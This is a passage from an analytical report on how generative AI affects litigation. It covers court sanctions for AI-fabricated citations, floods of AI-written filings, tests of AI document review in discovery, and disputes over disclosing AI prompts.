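A new closed-case survey could measure this if it covered pro se litigants as well as lawyers and recorded the number of requests and the hours each side spent responding. If requests had multiplied but hours had not, AI would be handling the extra requests. If both had grown, the recipients would be spending extra time that court records don't show.

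## Court rulings against AI-assisted filers

Docket counts don't measure how judges respond to filings, but rulings against people who used AI carelessly show part of that response. Most of these rulings concern fabricated citations. During 2026, judges also began to act against people whose papers were mainly too long or too numerous, a problem that is harder for courts to control than fabrication.

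### The count of fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps an online database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, meaning material that an AI model made up. The database generally includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Most entries involve fabricated citations, but the database also covers invented quotations and false descriptions of real cases.

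The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) reports 129 cases as of around the end of May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 as of late December. ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* (2026) gives a total of 2,022 as of September 7, 2026. Of those decisions, 1,379 came from the United States and 217 from Canada. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, found 2,184 a month later.

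| Date of the count | Decisions worldwide | Average added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 129 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | About 85 |
| September 5, 2026 | 2,022 | About 160 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | About 140 |

The monthly averages are more informative than the running total, which can only rise. The averages roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026 and then seem to have leveled off. The count of more than 1,300 for April 2026 in heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) is also consistent with a fairly steady pace this year.

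A steady pace of decisions could even mean that filers have become more careful. Shah and Levy's sample of complaints suggests that AI use kept growing into 2026. If AI-assisted filings multiplied while the number of decisions stayed level, a smaller share of those filings led to a decision. Fear of sanctions may be the reason, but models may also invent fewer cases now, or judges may no longer bother to write about a familiar problem. The increase in 2025 is just as ambiguous, because more people were using AI and more opponents had learned to check citations. The growing total therefore does not show that penalties failed to deter anyone.

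### Who the filers are

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) analyzed the American cases in the database up to October 7, 2025. People without lawyers accounted for 160 cases and lawyers for 114. In the lawyers' cases, half of the firms and government offices were solo practices, and another 40 percent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of these cases and the defendant in 31 percent. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, about half of which involved ChatGPT.

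Small practices make up much of the legal profession, so these figures don't prove that their lawyers are more careless. But a lawyer who works alone often has nobody else to check a draft.

The number of cases involving lawyers has since grown quickly. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeals court cited 497 American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database on August 7, 2026, more than four times the number Pfefferkorn had analyzed ten months earlier. Those cases made up a little over a third of the American total, compared with 42 percent in Pfefferkorn's data. The deterrence model predicted that sanctions would affect lawyers more than people with no license to lose. Lawyers' share of cases has fallen slightly at most, which only weakly supports that prediction.

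### How large the penalties are

The penalties vary widely. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that a magistrate judge in Oklahoma fined a man without a lawyer $500. The defense had asked for $7,000 for the time it said it spent on his filing, so if that figure is accurate, it had to absorb most of the cost. The man then asked a district judge to cancel the fine, which made more work for the court.

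In May 2026, another judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course for filing a brief with seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations. According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to correct them, then filed the brief without reviewing it. The judge warned that lawyers can no longer claim ignorance of AI's risks as a defense.

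The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) describes a much heavier penalty in Alabama. The judge also referred the lawyer to the state bar and recommended that it find him incompetent to practice. An Oregon order reached $109,700. Judges can also end the case. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a Florida case in which a federal court struck the complaint and dismissed the suit without prejudice, which generally leaves the plaintiff free to file again. The court relied on its inherent power, a local rule and section 1927.

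A case with fabricated citations can still have some merit. The man in Oklahoma was preparing for trial on his claim that a school had illegally removed him from his job, and the judge who imposed the $1,000 fine still granted part of the lawyer's motion. If courts dismissed every case with a fabricated citation, they would also dismiss some valid claims.

### Whether penalties change behavior

Following individual filers is a better test of deterrence than counting decisions, and some filers have not been deterred. In August 2025, a federal judge in Michigan warned a man without a lawyer to verify his citations. He continued to submit misleading filings, and the judge imposed $2,900 in sanctions that December, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025). A New York lawyer accused of using fabricated citations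 included new ones in his brief opposing sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wake Up Call*.

However, repeat offenders attract attention and may be unusual. Only five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's analysis, although one appeared in four within 30 days. Many of the lawyers who appeared only once had little time to offend again before the data ended. Some repeat filings may also predate the lawyer's first penalty.

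Many of these filers don't realize that their citations are false, so a penalty can work only by persuading them to check. Someone who cares only about money will check a brief when

f × p × s > k

where f is the chance that the draft has a fabricated citation, k is the cost of checking, and p and s are again the chance and size of a penalty.

Suppose checking a draft's citations takes two hours at $292 an hour, or $584. The other figures here are invented. If one draft in five has a fabricated citation and the penalty is $5,000, checking saves money on average only if courts punish more than 58 percent of fabricated citations. For a lawyer who would also lose $45,000 in future business, checking saves money if the chance of punishment is above about 6 percent.

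If a better model made the error in only one draft in fifty, the chance of punishment would again have to exceed 58 percent, even for the lawyer with the most to lose. Better models reduce errors but also weaken the incentive to look for the ones that remain. Automatic citation checking could offset this by making k very small.

Warnings may also fail because the AI, not the person warned, is doing the drafting. One judge has tried to address this by including instructions for AI agents in an opinion, according to Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026). If a litigant uploads the order to a model and asks for a reply, those instructions could affect the next draft.

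### Easy to prove, slower to punish

A fabricated citation is easy to prove because a clerk can search for the case in a few minutes. The court doesn't need to show that the lawyer lied. Rumberger's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* quotes a Florida appeals court that refused to accept a lack of intent to mislead as an excuse. LaGrone's (2026) *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* reports that, since June 2026, Florida's rules have also required filers to certify that their citations exist and are accurate.

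Punishing the filer still takes up the court's time. In *Capital Standard*, the judges found 46 instances of hallucinated authority in two briefs. The appeal failed because its arguments had no merit, but the court wrote a sixteen-page opinion to deal with the false authorities, according to Property Insurance Coverage Law, a legal blog. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that the court also fined the lawyer and referred him to the Florida Bar. The Alabama judge's opinion was about 12,000 words long.

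Judges can't avoid some of this effort, since they have to give the filer a chance to respond and then explain the penalty. But a judge who has written a long opinion to warn the profession may not need to write another for the next case. Courts could handle routine violations with a short standard order and save long opinions for serious misconduct.

### Fifty extra filings in Minnesota

Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man without a lawyer, wanted to get back into his former home. A federal court had already rejected his handwritten complaints. *Thanks to AI, Folks Don't Think They Need Lawyers Anymore* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times article, says he then used ChatGPT and Claude to produce a typed lawsuit and 50 more filings, including one he called a "case law synthesis".

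The new case also ended in dismissal, although AI had made Sauve's papers look more professional. The court had far more of them to process. According to TechSpot, someone had to read every filing, and a clerk had to caption each one and enter it on the public docket. If this took an average of 15 minutes per filing, the 50 extra filings took the court more than 12 hours.

Patrick Schiltz, the court's chief judge, ordered that any further filings be "shredded without any additional notice". He also warned that litigants cannot overwhelm a court with paper and expect judges to search it for a viable claim. Judges in the same district have cited *In re Tyler*, a 1988 appeals court decision, when restricting other filers, and Schiltz's order probably rests on similar authority.

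Shredding saves more time than an ordinary prefiling order because staff only have to recognize the sender, not read requests for permission to file. But they could destroy a paper that matters, such as a legitimate request to correct a mistake. The Ninth Circuit's safeguards in *De Long* are meant to keep restrictions from going too far, though they don't bind courts in Minnesota, which is in a different circuit.

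Weaker restrictions can also fail. In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (2025), which did not concern AI, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found that two earlier limits on a plaintiff's filings had not stopped his misconduct.

### Florida's response to excessive filings

Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal has dealt with excessive filings by a lawyer and by a self-represented litigant. The lawyer, Jaclyn Soroka, represented one side in a Broward County divorce. She tried to have the trial judge disqualified and, when that failed, asked the appeals court to intervene.

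In September 2026, three appeals judges denied Soroka's motion, calling it "legally insufficient, frivolous, and untimely" and describing her filings as unfocused "AI slop" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). They wrote that "abusive AI filing clogs dockets and undermines the administration of justice." Soroka told Law.com that she does not use AI to generate court filings.

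The judges gave Soroka ten days to explain, without using AI, why they should not sanction her. Florida appeals courts can issue this kind of order under appellate Rule 9.410(a), which another panel used in Florida District Court of Appeal's *Gutierrez v. In Re* (2024). Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp”* that she replied with 82 pages and that in October the court referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. That order would not be final until the court had dealt with any request for a rehearing.

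The September criticism was mainly about length and incoherence, but some of the clearest findings in October concerned false statements. Soroka had argued that the trial judge mocked her by mispronouncing her name, citing misspellings in an unofficial transcript. The appeals judges found that the transcript misspelled her name nine times but also misspelled nine other people's names a total of 61 times. Soroka also admitted that a filing in the trial court had attributed a long, incorrect quotation to an appeals court decision, and she blamed human error and time pressure. Judges can much more easily demonstrate errors like these than prove that 82 pages were unnecessary.

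In November, the same court restricted filings by Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction who was representing himself. Jones had filed more than 70 documents with a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). The judges told the clerk to reject anything else he filed in the case unless a Florida lawyer in good standing had signed it.

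Seventy documents in that period is only about four a month, which a determined person could write without AI. Florida courts were also using this remedy before the recent rise in AI filings. In *Gutierrez*, the judges considered the same kind of ban for a man in an estate dispute. In May 2026, the Fourth District imposed a ban partly because of AI hallucinations, in a case that the *Capital Standard* judges cite. In July, a Florida panel threatened a woman with one, finding her brief full of "nonsense" and "legal double talk", according to Mealey's *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award* (2026).

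Requiring a lawyer's signature is easy to enforce, because a clerk can check for one without reading the document. If a lawyer charges $2,000 to review and sign a motion, the filer pays roughly what filing cost before AI, and the lawyer risks sanctions for signing a baseless one. But someone who cannot afford a lawyer may be unable to file even a valid motion. Courts can reasonably take that risk with a person who has already filed dozens of abusive papers, but the requirement would be a harsh response to a newcomer's first bad filing.

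### A warning from British Columbia

In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, a civil case in which a man without a lawyer said he had used AI to prepare his submissions. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Griffin did not identify any particular AI errors in them. She was concerned that courts were receiving more long, incomprehensible papers full of legal-sounding language with no basis in established law. She suspected that AI had produced at least some of these papers and blamed it for an increasingly aggressive tone.

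Griffin relied on judges' ordinary control over their time rather than a new penalty. "Judges are a limited human resource," she wrote, and they will not always be able to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. This approach reduces the work of judging instead of trying to make filing more burdensome, since a judge who can reject 30 irrelevant arguments in one paragraph is less burdened by a filing that raises 60.

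However, a filer who gets only a short explanation may not understand why an argument failed, and may try it again or appeal. An appeals court also needs to know the judge's reasons. Even to write a short explanation, the judge has to read enough of the filing to be confident that a good argument isn't hidden among the bad ones.

Other judges share Griffin's concern. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that some judges and tribunal members had said AI was adding significantly to their workload. In Austria, judges and prosecutors protested for a week over staff shortages, and Colliander reports that they named AI as one of the causes. The head of the judges' association described 400-page filings that AI writes almost instantly but a person needs far longer to read. Both groups want more resources, but neither gave figures for the extra hours. Alex Mok, a Vancouver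 lawyer, pointed out that British Columbia already had too few judges to hear every application, for reasons that go beyond AI.

### When both sides use AI

*This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both were using AI to argue it. Courts generally have inherent power to disqualify lawyers who appear before them.

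Removing a lawyer from a case is a severe remedy because much of the burden falls on the client, who has to find and pay a new lawyer. The new lawyer must then learn the case from the beginning. The court also loses time ruling on the removal and postponing deadlines, and it may have to consider new versions of the same motions.

Cases like this could become a serious problem because courts rely on each side to check the other's work. Opposing parties started nearly all the Rule 11 matters in the Federal Judicial Center's case files. If neither lawyer reads the other's papers carefully, the judge has to check them. A lawyer who has also filed unchecked AI work has little reason to draw attention to the opponent's.

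### False filings and excessive ones

Fabricated citations and excessive filings need different remedies.

| | Fabricated citation | Accurate but pointless filing |
|---|---|---|
| How a judge finds the problem | Looks up the citation | Reads the whole paper, and sometimes earlier ones |
| Which duty the filer breaks | To make a reasonable inquiry | Often none, unless the paper is frivolous or meant to harass |
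| Likely effect of better AI | Fewer false citations | More polished papers that are harder to dismiss quickly |
| Typical response | Fine, fee award or referral to the bar | Limits on the person's future filings |

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in specialist legal AI tools. Those tests used older systems, and such errors should become less common as models improve and more people check their citations.

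Better AI could make pointless filings more or less common. A litigant who gets honest advice from a model might learn that an argument is hopeless, or that one short motion would be better than ten long ones. But a litigant who insists can use the same model to write ten motions with real citations and correct quotations. Each might be arguable enough to satisfy Rule 11, and the judge would have to read all of them.

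Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University, have proposed a definition of AI slop that could apply to such papers. According to ComplexDiscovery, they define it as output that takes little effort to produce, shifts a burden onto the recipient, and tends to damage the field it enters. Even a factually accurate document can meet this definition.

This describes the burden on courts well, but it would be hard to enforce as a rule. Judges can see how long a filing is, but not the effort behind it. Soroka told the court that she had read and checked every word she filed. A tenant might also use AI to write a clear two-page complaint in five minutes, and a court should welcome it. A rule based on length, repetition and relevance would be easier to apply than one based on effort.

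### Filings that never lead to a ruling

Charlotin's database can't measure how often people submit fabricated citations. Charlotin notes that it does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. It counts court decisions about false citations, so it misses those that nobody notices, those that a lawyer withdraws after an opponent's warning, and those that a judge ignores because the case fails for another reason. It also misses successful uses of AI, since judges have little reason to mention AI when a brief is accurate and helpful.

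The record of rulings on excessive filings is even less complete, because no comparable database covers them. The Fourth District may have ruled repeatedly because its judges are unusually willing to act, rather than because abuse is unusually common in its part of Florida. Judges often infer AI use from the writing, so they may sometimes blame AI for bad filings that a person wrote.

Researchers could measure how often briefs contain fabricated citations, and what share of them courts catch, by looking up every citation in a random sample of briefs from each quarter. To test deterrence, they could compare lawyers' error rates before and after a local judge announced a large penalty, using lawyers in similar districts as a comparison group. Measuring pointless filings would cost much more because experienced lawyers would have to read each filing in full, and they would sometimes disagree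 about whether it served a purpose.

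## Tests of AI in discovery, and the first discovery disputes over it

People who receive discovery requests can also use AI, mainly to read documents and decide which ones a request covers. So far it has made some parts of responding much cheaper and barely changed the cost of others.

### How a party answers a document request

A company usually answers a document request in five steps:

1. It collects emails, files and messages from the people most likely to have relevant records, whom lawyers call custodians.
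2. It runs keyword searches to shrink the collection.
3. Lawyers or software review what remains and pick out the responsive documents, meaning those the request covers.
4. Lawyers check the responsive documents for privileged material.
5. The company produces the rest to its opponent.

Generative AI has affected the third step most. Older review software learns from documents lawyers have already labeled and predicts which others are responsive, while a language model works from written instructions. Law firms already write instructions, sometimes dozens of pages long, for human reviewers. *Beyond the Bar*, the first study of GPT-4 review in a live legal matter, tested whether a model could follow them.

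Researchers judge a review mainly by its recall, the share of all responsive documents that it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it flags that are responsive. Suppose 100 documents in a collection of 1,000 are responsive, and a review flags 160 documents, 80 of them correctly. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 50 percent. The other 20 responsive documents are among the 840 it discarded, so its elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are responsive, is only 2.4 percent. A review can therefore have a low elusion rate and still miss a fifth of the responsive documents.

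### A test on opioid industry documents

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two document reviews, using 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence about compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a mention of opioid sales was not enough. In one review, a lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity aiR, a widely used generative AI tool. In the other, a team of 24 people read documents in an order chosen by older machine-learning software. An expert who had not seen the AI's answers then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as responsive.

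Robert Keeling, who led the study, summarized the results in *Results Are In* on Relativity's website. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals from *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026).

| | Generative AI | Human team with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |
| Recall | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
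| Precision | 29% (23–35%) | 39% (30–48%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |

The AI saved a great deal of human time, but its advantage in recall is less certain. Cormack and Grossman point out that the two reviews used different rules. Every document the AI flagged counted as found, but a document flagged by the older software counted only if a human reviewer agreed. When Cormack and Grossman gave human reviewers the final say in both, recall was 60 percent for the AI and 64 percent for the older software; when they gave the software the final say, the figures were 88 and 97 percent. But the older software had selected about three-quarters of the collection, far too much to produce without further review.

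Cormack and Grossman also tested a method they had helped develop, which learned from 2,000 of the human team's decisions and performed about as well as the generative AI. Labeling 2,000 documents at 40 an hour takes 50 hours, so most of the saving in human time didn't require a language model. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in this comparison, as does Keeling, who has promoted the AI result on the AI vendor's website.

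Human reviewers often disagree about what is responsive, which limits how precisely any test can measure accuracy. The expert rejected 61 percent of the documents that the human team had marked as responsive. When he reconsidered 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had flagged, this time with the AI's reasoning in front of him, he changed ten to responsive. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that nobody checked whether the AI's reasoning could also have led him to reverse correct decisions. He may have corrected real mistakes or been persuaded by a fluent explanation.

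Lower precision also creates work later. Based on the sample, the AI would flag about 10,100 of the 45,004 documents, compared with about 5,400 for the human team. Someone has to check the extra 4,700 for privilege, and the opponent has to read any that the company produces. At 40 documents an hour, each task would take about 117 hours. The AI review would still take far less labor overall, but some of the work would fall on the requesting party.

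This was one test on one set of documents, about a subject the press has covered heavily. The AI might do worse in a dispute over an obscure industrial part.

Accurate review software also predates generative AI. Cormack and Grossman cite tests from 2009 on about 569,000 emails, in which software-assisted reviews had precision of 67 to 88 percent and recall of 69 to 87 percent. Peck (2026) recalls that in 2012, as a federal magistrate judge, he wrote the first judicial opinion approving such software. Cheap and accurate review has therefore been available for some large cases for over a decade, and generative AI mainly makes it easier to set up.

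### What review costs per document

Keeling, then at the law firm Sidley Austin, gave rough prices at an event described in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. Human review cost just over a dollar per document, and generative AI review about 15 cents. A person could review about 40 documents an hour and the AI about two a second, so the AI was about 180 times as fast but only about seven times cheaper.

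Prices have probably fallen since then. Finnegan, a law firm, describes a price war that began in October 2025, when Relativity announced it would include AI-assisted review in its subscription. But Cormack and Grossman found that the subscription included only a limited allowance, with extra charges beyond it, and Relativity declined to tell them the size of either. Respondents to a 2026 industry survey were also often unsure what AI review cost, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026). A judge weighing the expense of a request may therefore struggle to get a reliable figure.

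### Trials of legal drafting

Several randomized trials have also tested AI in legal writing and analysis. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 were consistently much faster, but their work was only slightly better.

Newer tools also improved quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, researchers assigned students to use OpenAI's o1-preview model, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools saved substantial time, and work on four of the six tasks was considerably better with AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine. The improvement was mostly in litigation tasks and did not extend to drafting a contract. In a later trial with about 100 law students, AI raised overall performance by nearly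 60 percent, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

The students knew that someone would grade their work, so these trials measured reasonably careful drafting. They suggest that AI helps a careful lawyer moderately. A party that sends out AI text without reading it saves much more time. The earlier example, in which AI cut the cost of a paper from $2,000 to $5, assumed almost no human effort, so the trials don't contradict it.

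### Which costs remain

Companies still have to collect and store their data before AI can read it. In *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026) call this costly and slow, and point out that copying someone's phone also intrudes on their privacy.

AI can help check documents for privilege, but a mistake can reveal a client's confidential legal advice to its opponent. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) advises lawyers to keep human review because they remain responsible for the AI's decisions.

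The two sides must also still talk before asking a judge to intervene. In *White v. Walmart* (2026), an employment case in which Walmart complained of incomplete discovery responses, the court reminded the lawyers that relying only on AI-generated responses did not satisfy this duty.

Depositions still take up people's time, however much AI helps with the preparation. In an antitrust suit against LinkedIn, the plaintiffs used documents from multiple custodians to argue for more than the usual ten depositions. The judge decided that ten was too few but 27 was too many, and that a person's files can be worth collecting even if the person isn't worth questioning (Berman, 2026, *Ten depositions are too few for this case*). Cheaper document review could increase the pressure for more depositions by giving parties more people to question.

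The table below applies these differences to the $40,000 document request from the earlier discussion of settlements. The breakdown is invented, but the reduction in review costs is based on Keeling's prices.

| Step | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, processing and storage | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Review for responsiveness | $24,000 | $3,600 |
| Privilege check | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Negotiation with the opponent | $3,000 | $3,000 |
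| Total | $40,000 | $17,100 |

The cost of responding to a request falls by 57 percent, while the cost of making one falls from $2,000 to $5, or by more than 99 percent. If every cost grows in proportion to the material requested, the requester can bring the responding party's bill back up to $40,000 by asking for about 2.3 times as much, which most requesters can do by adding a few sentences.

### Does cheaper review justify broader requests?

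Cheaper review could lead judges to approve requests they would once have called disproportionate. Robey-Phillips and Solinger, who advise companies under investigation, say that opposing parties and the government sometimes act as though AI has made burden a minor concern. Some prosecutors insist that companies use AI on the documents before narrowing them with search terms.

The LinkedIn case, called *Schulte v. LinkedIn* in this dispute, produced an early ruling on such a demand. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings on the files of 19 custodians, then use Relativity aiR to identify the responsive documents among the results. The plaintiffs asked the court to prohibit the search strings and make LinkedIn run the AI on all the files. They argued that searching first "artificially" reduced the number of documents the AI would review.

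Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on June 30, 2026. Two custodians' files alone totaled about 800 gigabytes. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that she found LinkedIn would face significant costs for processing, hosting and human review. The plaintiffs had also not argued that any particular search string was too narrow, so she told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days.

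A rough calculation supports her concern. The searches left 204,444 documents, which would cost about $204,000 for humans to review at a dollar each, or $31,000 for AI at 15 cents each. If reviewing all the files had meant ten times as many documents, AI review would have cost about $307,000, more than human review of the smaller set. The tenfold increase is a guess, but it shows how a larger collection can cancel the savings from a lower price per document.

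An eDiscovery company executive concluded from the ruling that cheaper review did not entitle anyone to more documents. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes the ruling more narrowly, as a decision about the document volumes and evidence in this case. That reading is more convincing, because Beeler did not hold that lower review costs are irrelevant, and her decision does not bind other judges.

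The argument for broader discovery would be stronger if the company had already collected and stored the extra documents. Reviewing another 20,000 documents would then cost about $3,000 instead of $20,000, plus the privilege check.

Parties that estimate burden in hours of human review may also find their estimates harder to defend. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, the New York Times opposed producing material from its internal AI tools, arguing that reviewing about 80,000 entries would take more than 1,300 hours, according to the National Law Review. A magistrate judge agreed in September 2025 that the request was disproportionate, and also found the material irrelevant. At two documents a second, AI could read that many entries in about 11 hours. The Times would still have had to check the results, and faster review would not have made the material relevant.

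### How much a party must reveal about its review

The LinkedIn plaintiffs also asked for the AI review's error rate, an estimate of the responsive documents it had missed, and the number of people checking it. Beeler treated these requests as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side answered a discovery request, which courts disfavor unless there is a specific sign that something is missing. LinkedIn had already disclosed that the AI would make the final decisions and that people would check samples, which was more than the parties' existing agreement required.

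Under her approach, a party's use of AI does not automatically lead to a second round of discovery. But requesters may not be able to identify a specific gap, because only the producing party has the discarded documents needed to estimate what the review missed.

The opioid test shows how a bad review could go unnoticed. The human team's quality check indicated that it had found 100 percent of the responsive documents, but the expert's random sample put the figure at 64 percent. Cameron explains that the check sampled documents the team had set aside in the usual way, and missed those that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. The software also used those mistakes as training examples. A company could rely on a standard check in good faith, miss a third of the responsive documents, and not be ordered to disclose more.

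This problem arose in a review led by people, so it is a reason to test the whole process rather than to distrust AI in particular. Parties can agree in advance to test a random sample of all the documents, including rejected ones, and can agree on which results to share. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the two sides negotiated a protocol that treats generative AI review as a separate category, according to Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026). Negotiating such agreements takes time but could prevent a longer dispute later.

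In *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious about letting AI make final decisions. It accepted AI as a supplement to human review, with rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case. It neither required nor prohibited the use of AI.

### AI-written discovery papers in court

Most of the reported rulings on AI-written discovery papers concern motions about discovery, or failures to answer requests, rather than the number of requests.

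In a Florida suit against Tesla, a man without a lawyer filed four discovery motions. In three of them, he asked the court to order fuller answers to his interrogatories, requests for admission and document requests. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Second Order on Discovery Motions* (2025) dealt with these motions and with the fabricated cases he had cited. Fabricated citations don't settle whether a company has good reasons for refusing to answer, so the judge still has to examine the disputed requests.

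AI can also help a party resist discovery. In a Texas bankruptcy case, a lawyer tried to block discovery requests with motions that contained fabricated quotations and cases. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the opponent's lawyers and paralegals spent 44.6 hours on the matter. The judge ordered the lawyer and his clients to pay the resulting $29,877 in fees and required the lawyer to take a six-hour course on generative AI. The award covered the opponent's reported time but not the court's work, which included cataloguing the errors across seven pages of the ruling.

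People without lawyers may also overestimate how much AI can do for them. AI can explain a discovery request, but the litigant still has to find and hand over the records. In a discrimination suit against Delta Air Lines, a woman representing herself tried to use ChatGPT in a deposition. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that the judge extended the discovery deadlines several times, then dismissed the case permanently because she repeatedly failed to meet her discovery obligations.

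### The order to produce an expert's prompts

Parties have also begun to seek discovery about the use of AI. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a Connecticut lawsuit over a petroleum storage terminal, Shell sought the AI prompts that the historian Naomi Oreskes used to prepare her expert report for the plaintiff. Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the plaintiff to produce them on May 18, 2026. The order appears to be the first federal decision of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026).

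Farrish reasoned that an opponent is entitled to examine an expert's methods, and that the prompts had influenced which documents Oreskes read. In his view, the prompts were like the formulas or computer code that experts already have to disclose. This reasoning is sensible when an expert relies on AI to select evidence, since a badly worded prompt could leave out documents that contradict the report. It is less persuasive when an expert only uses AI to correct grammar.

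The plaintiff asked the district judge to overturn the order. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the plaintiff argued the prompts do not exist. The judge put the order on hold while considering the objection. Shell opposed the delay in a 20-page brief, arguing that AI should not get "special, unwritten discovery rules" (eDiscovery Today (2026)). UIC Law Library's account of events in July described the order as still on hold. By then, one request about an expert's working methods had led to a magistrate judge's order, an emergency motion, at least one long brief and a review by a second judge.

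Litigants' own prompts have more protection. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado magistrate judge held in March 2026 that the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, covers how a person without a lawyer uses AI to prepare a case. Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) adds that the person still had to reveal which AI tool they used. The judge also approved a confidentiality order that allows the use of AI tools that meet certain conditions.

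Questions about AI may nevertheless become routine. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* advises companies to add them to their standard discovery requests and to ask self-represented opponents for the prompts they used to prepare their court papers. It recommends keeping these requests targeted and proportional. But once the questions are in a template, a company can send them in every case at almost no cost, and each opponent has to answer or object.

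### More requests or cheaper answers

No study appears to have counted how many discovery requests parties have served per case since generative AI arrived. The available evidence is consistent with both the arms race that Curl and colleagues expect and cheaper discovery that leads to fewer disputes.

The LinkedIn plaintiffs' demand for a review of every file and the new requests for AI prompts are what one would expect early in an arms race. But they come from a handful of reported disputes, which are a poor sample of ordinary cases. When a company uses AI to answer a request quickly and its opponent is satisfied, there is no ruling to report.

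Keeling's account of large merger investigations supports the more optimistic view. He estimates that responding to a government request for documents once took 300 to 500 lawyers, that older software reduced this to 80 to 120, and that generative AI reduced it to 30 to 50. These figures come from one practitioner, and a merger investigation differs from a lawsuit because the company usually can't retaliate with requests of its own.

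The LinkedIn case also contains some encouraging evidence. The plaintiffs never challenged the plan to let AI make the final decisions on 204,444 documents, although many lawyers would once have expected them to. They instead disputed which documents the AI should read and what LinkedIn should reveal about the results.

Companies that host documents for litigation could help researchers find out which effect is larger by sharing how many documents customers load, review and produce in each case. Researchers would need to compare similar cases over time, because the amount of data companies keep is also growing for reasons unrelated to litigation.

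## Proposals that limit who can file and how much

AI has made filings easier to draft. Courts could partly offset this by charging for filings, capping them, or requiring permission to file. Governments have tried versions of this with American prisoners and in British employment tribunals. Filings fell sharply both times, but the remaining claims were no more successful.

### Fees and costs orders

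Once a plaintiff has paid the $405 fee for a federal civil case, motions in the district court are generally free. In the earlier worked example, AI lowered the threshold for an abusive motion from $2,100 to $105. A $50 fee per motion would raise the threshold only to $155. Restoring the old threshold would take a fee of $1,995, which would also stop most people with a valid motion from filing it.

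In July 2025, Congress raised the fee for most motions to reopen or reconsider an immigration case from $145 or less to $900. The increase had nothing to do with AI, but it could provide evidence of how people respond to a fee on a single motion.

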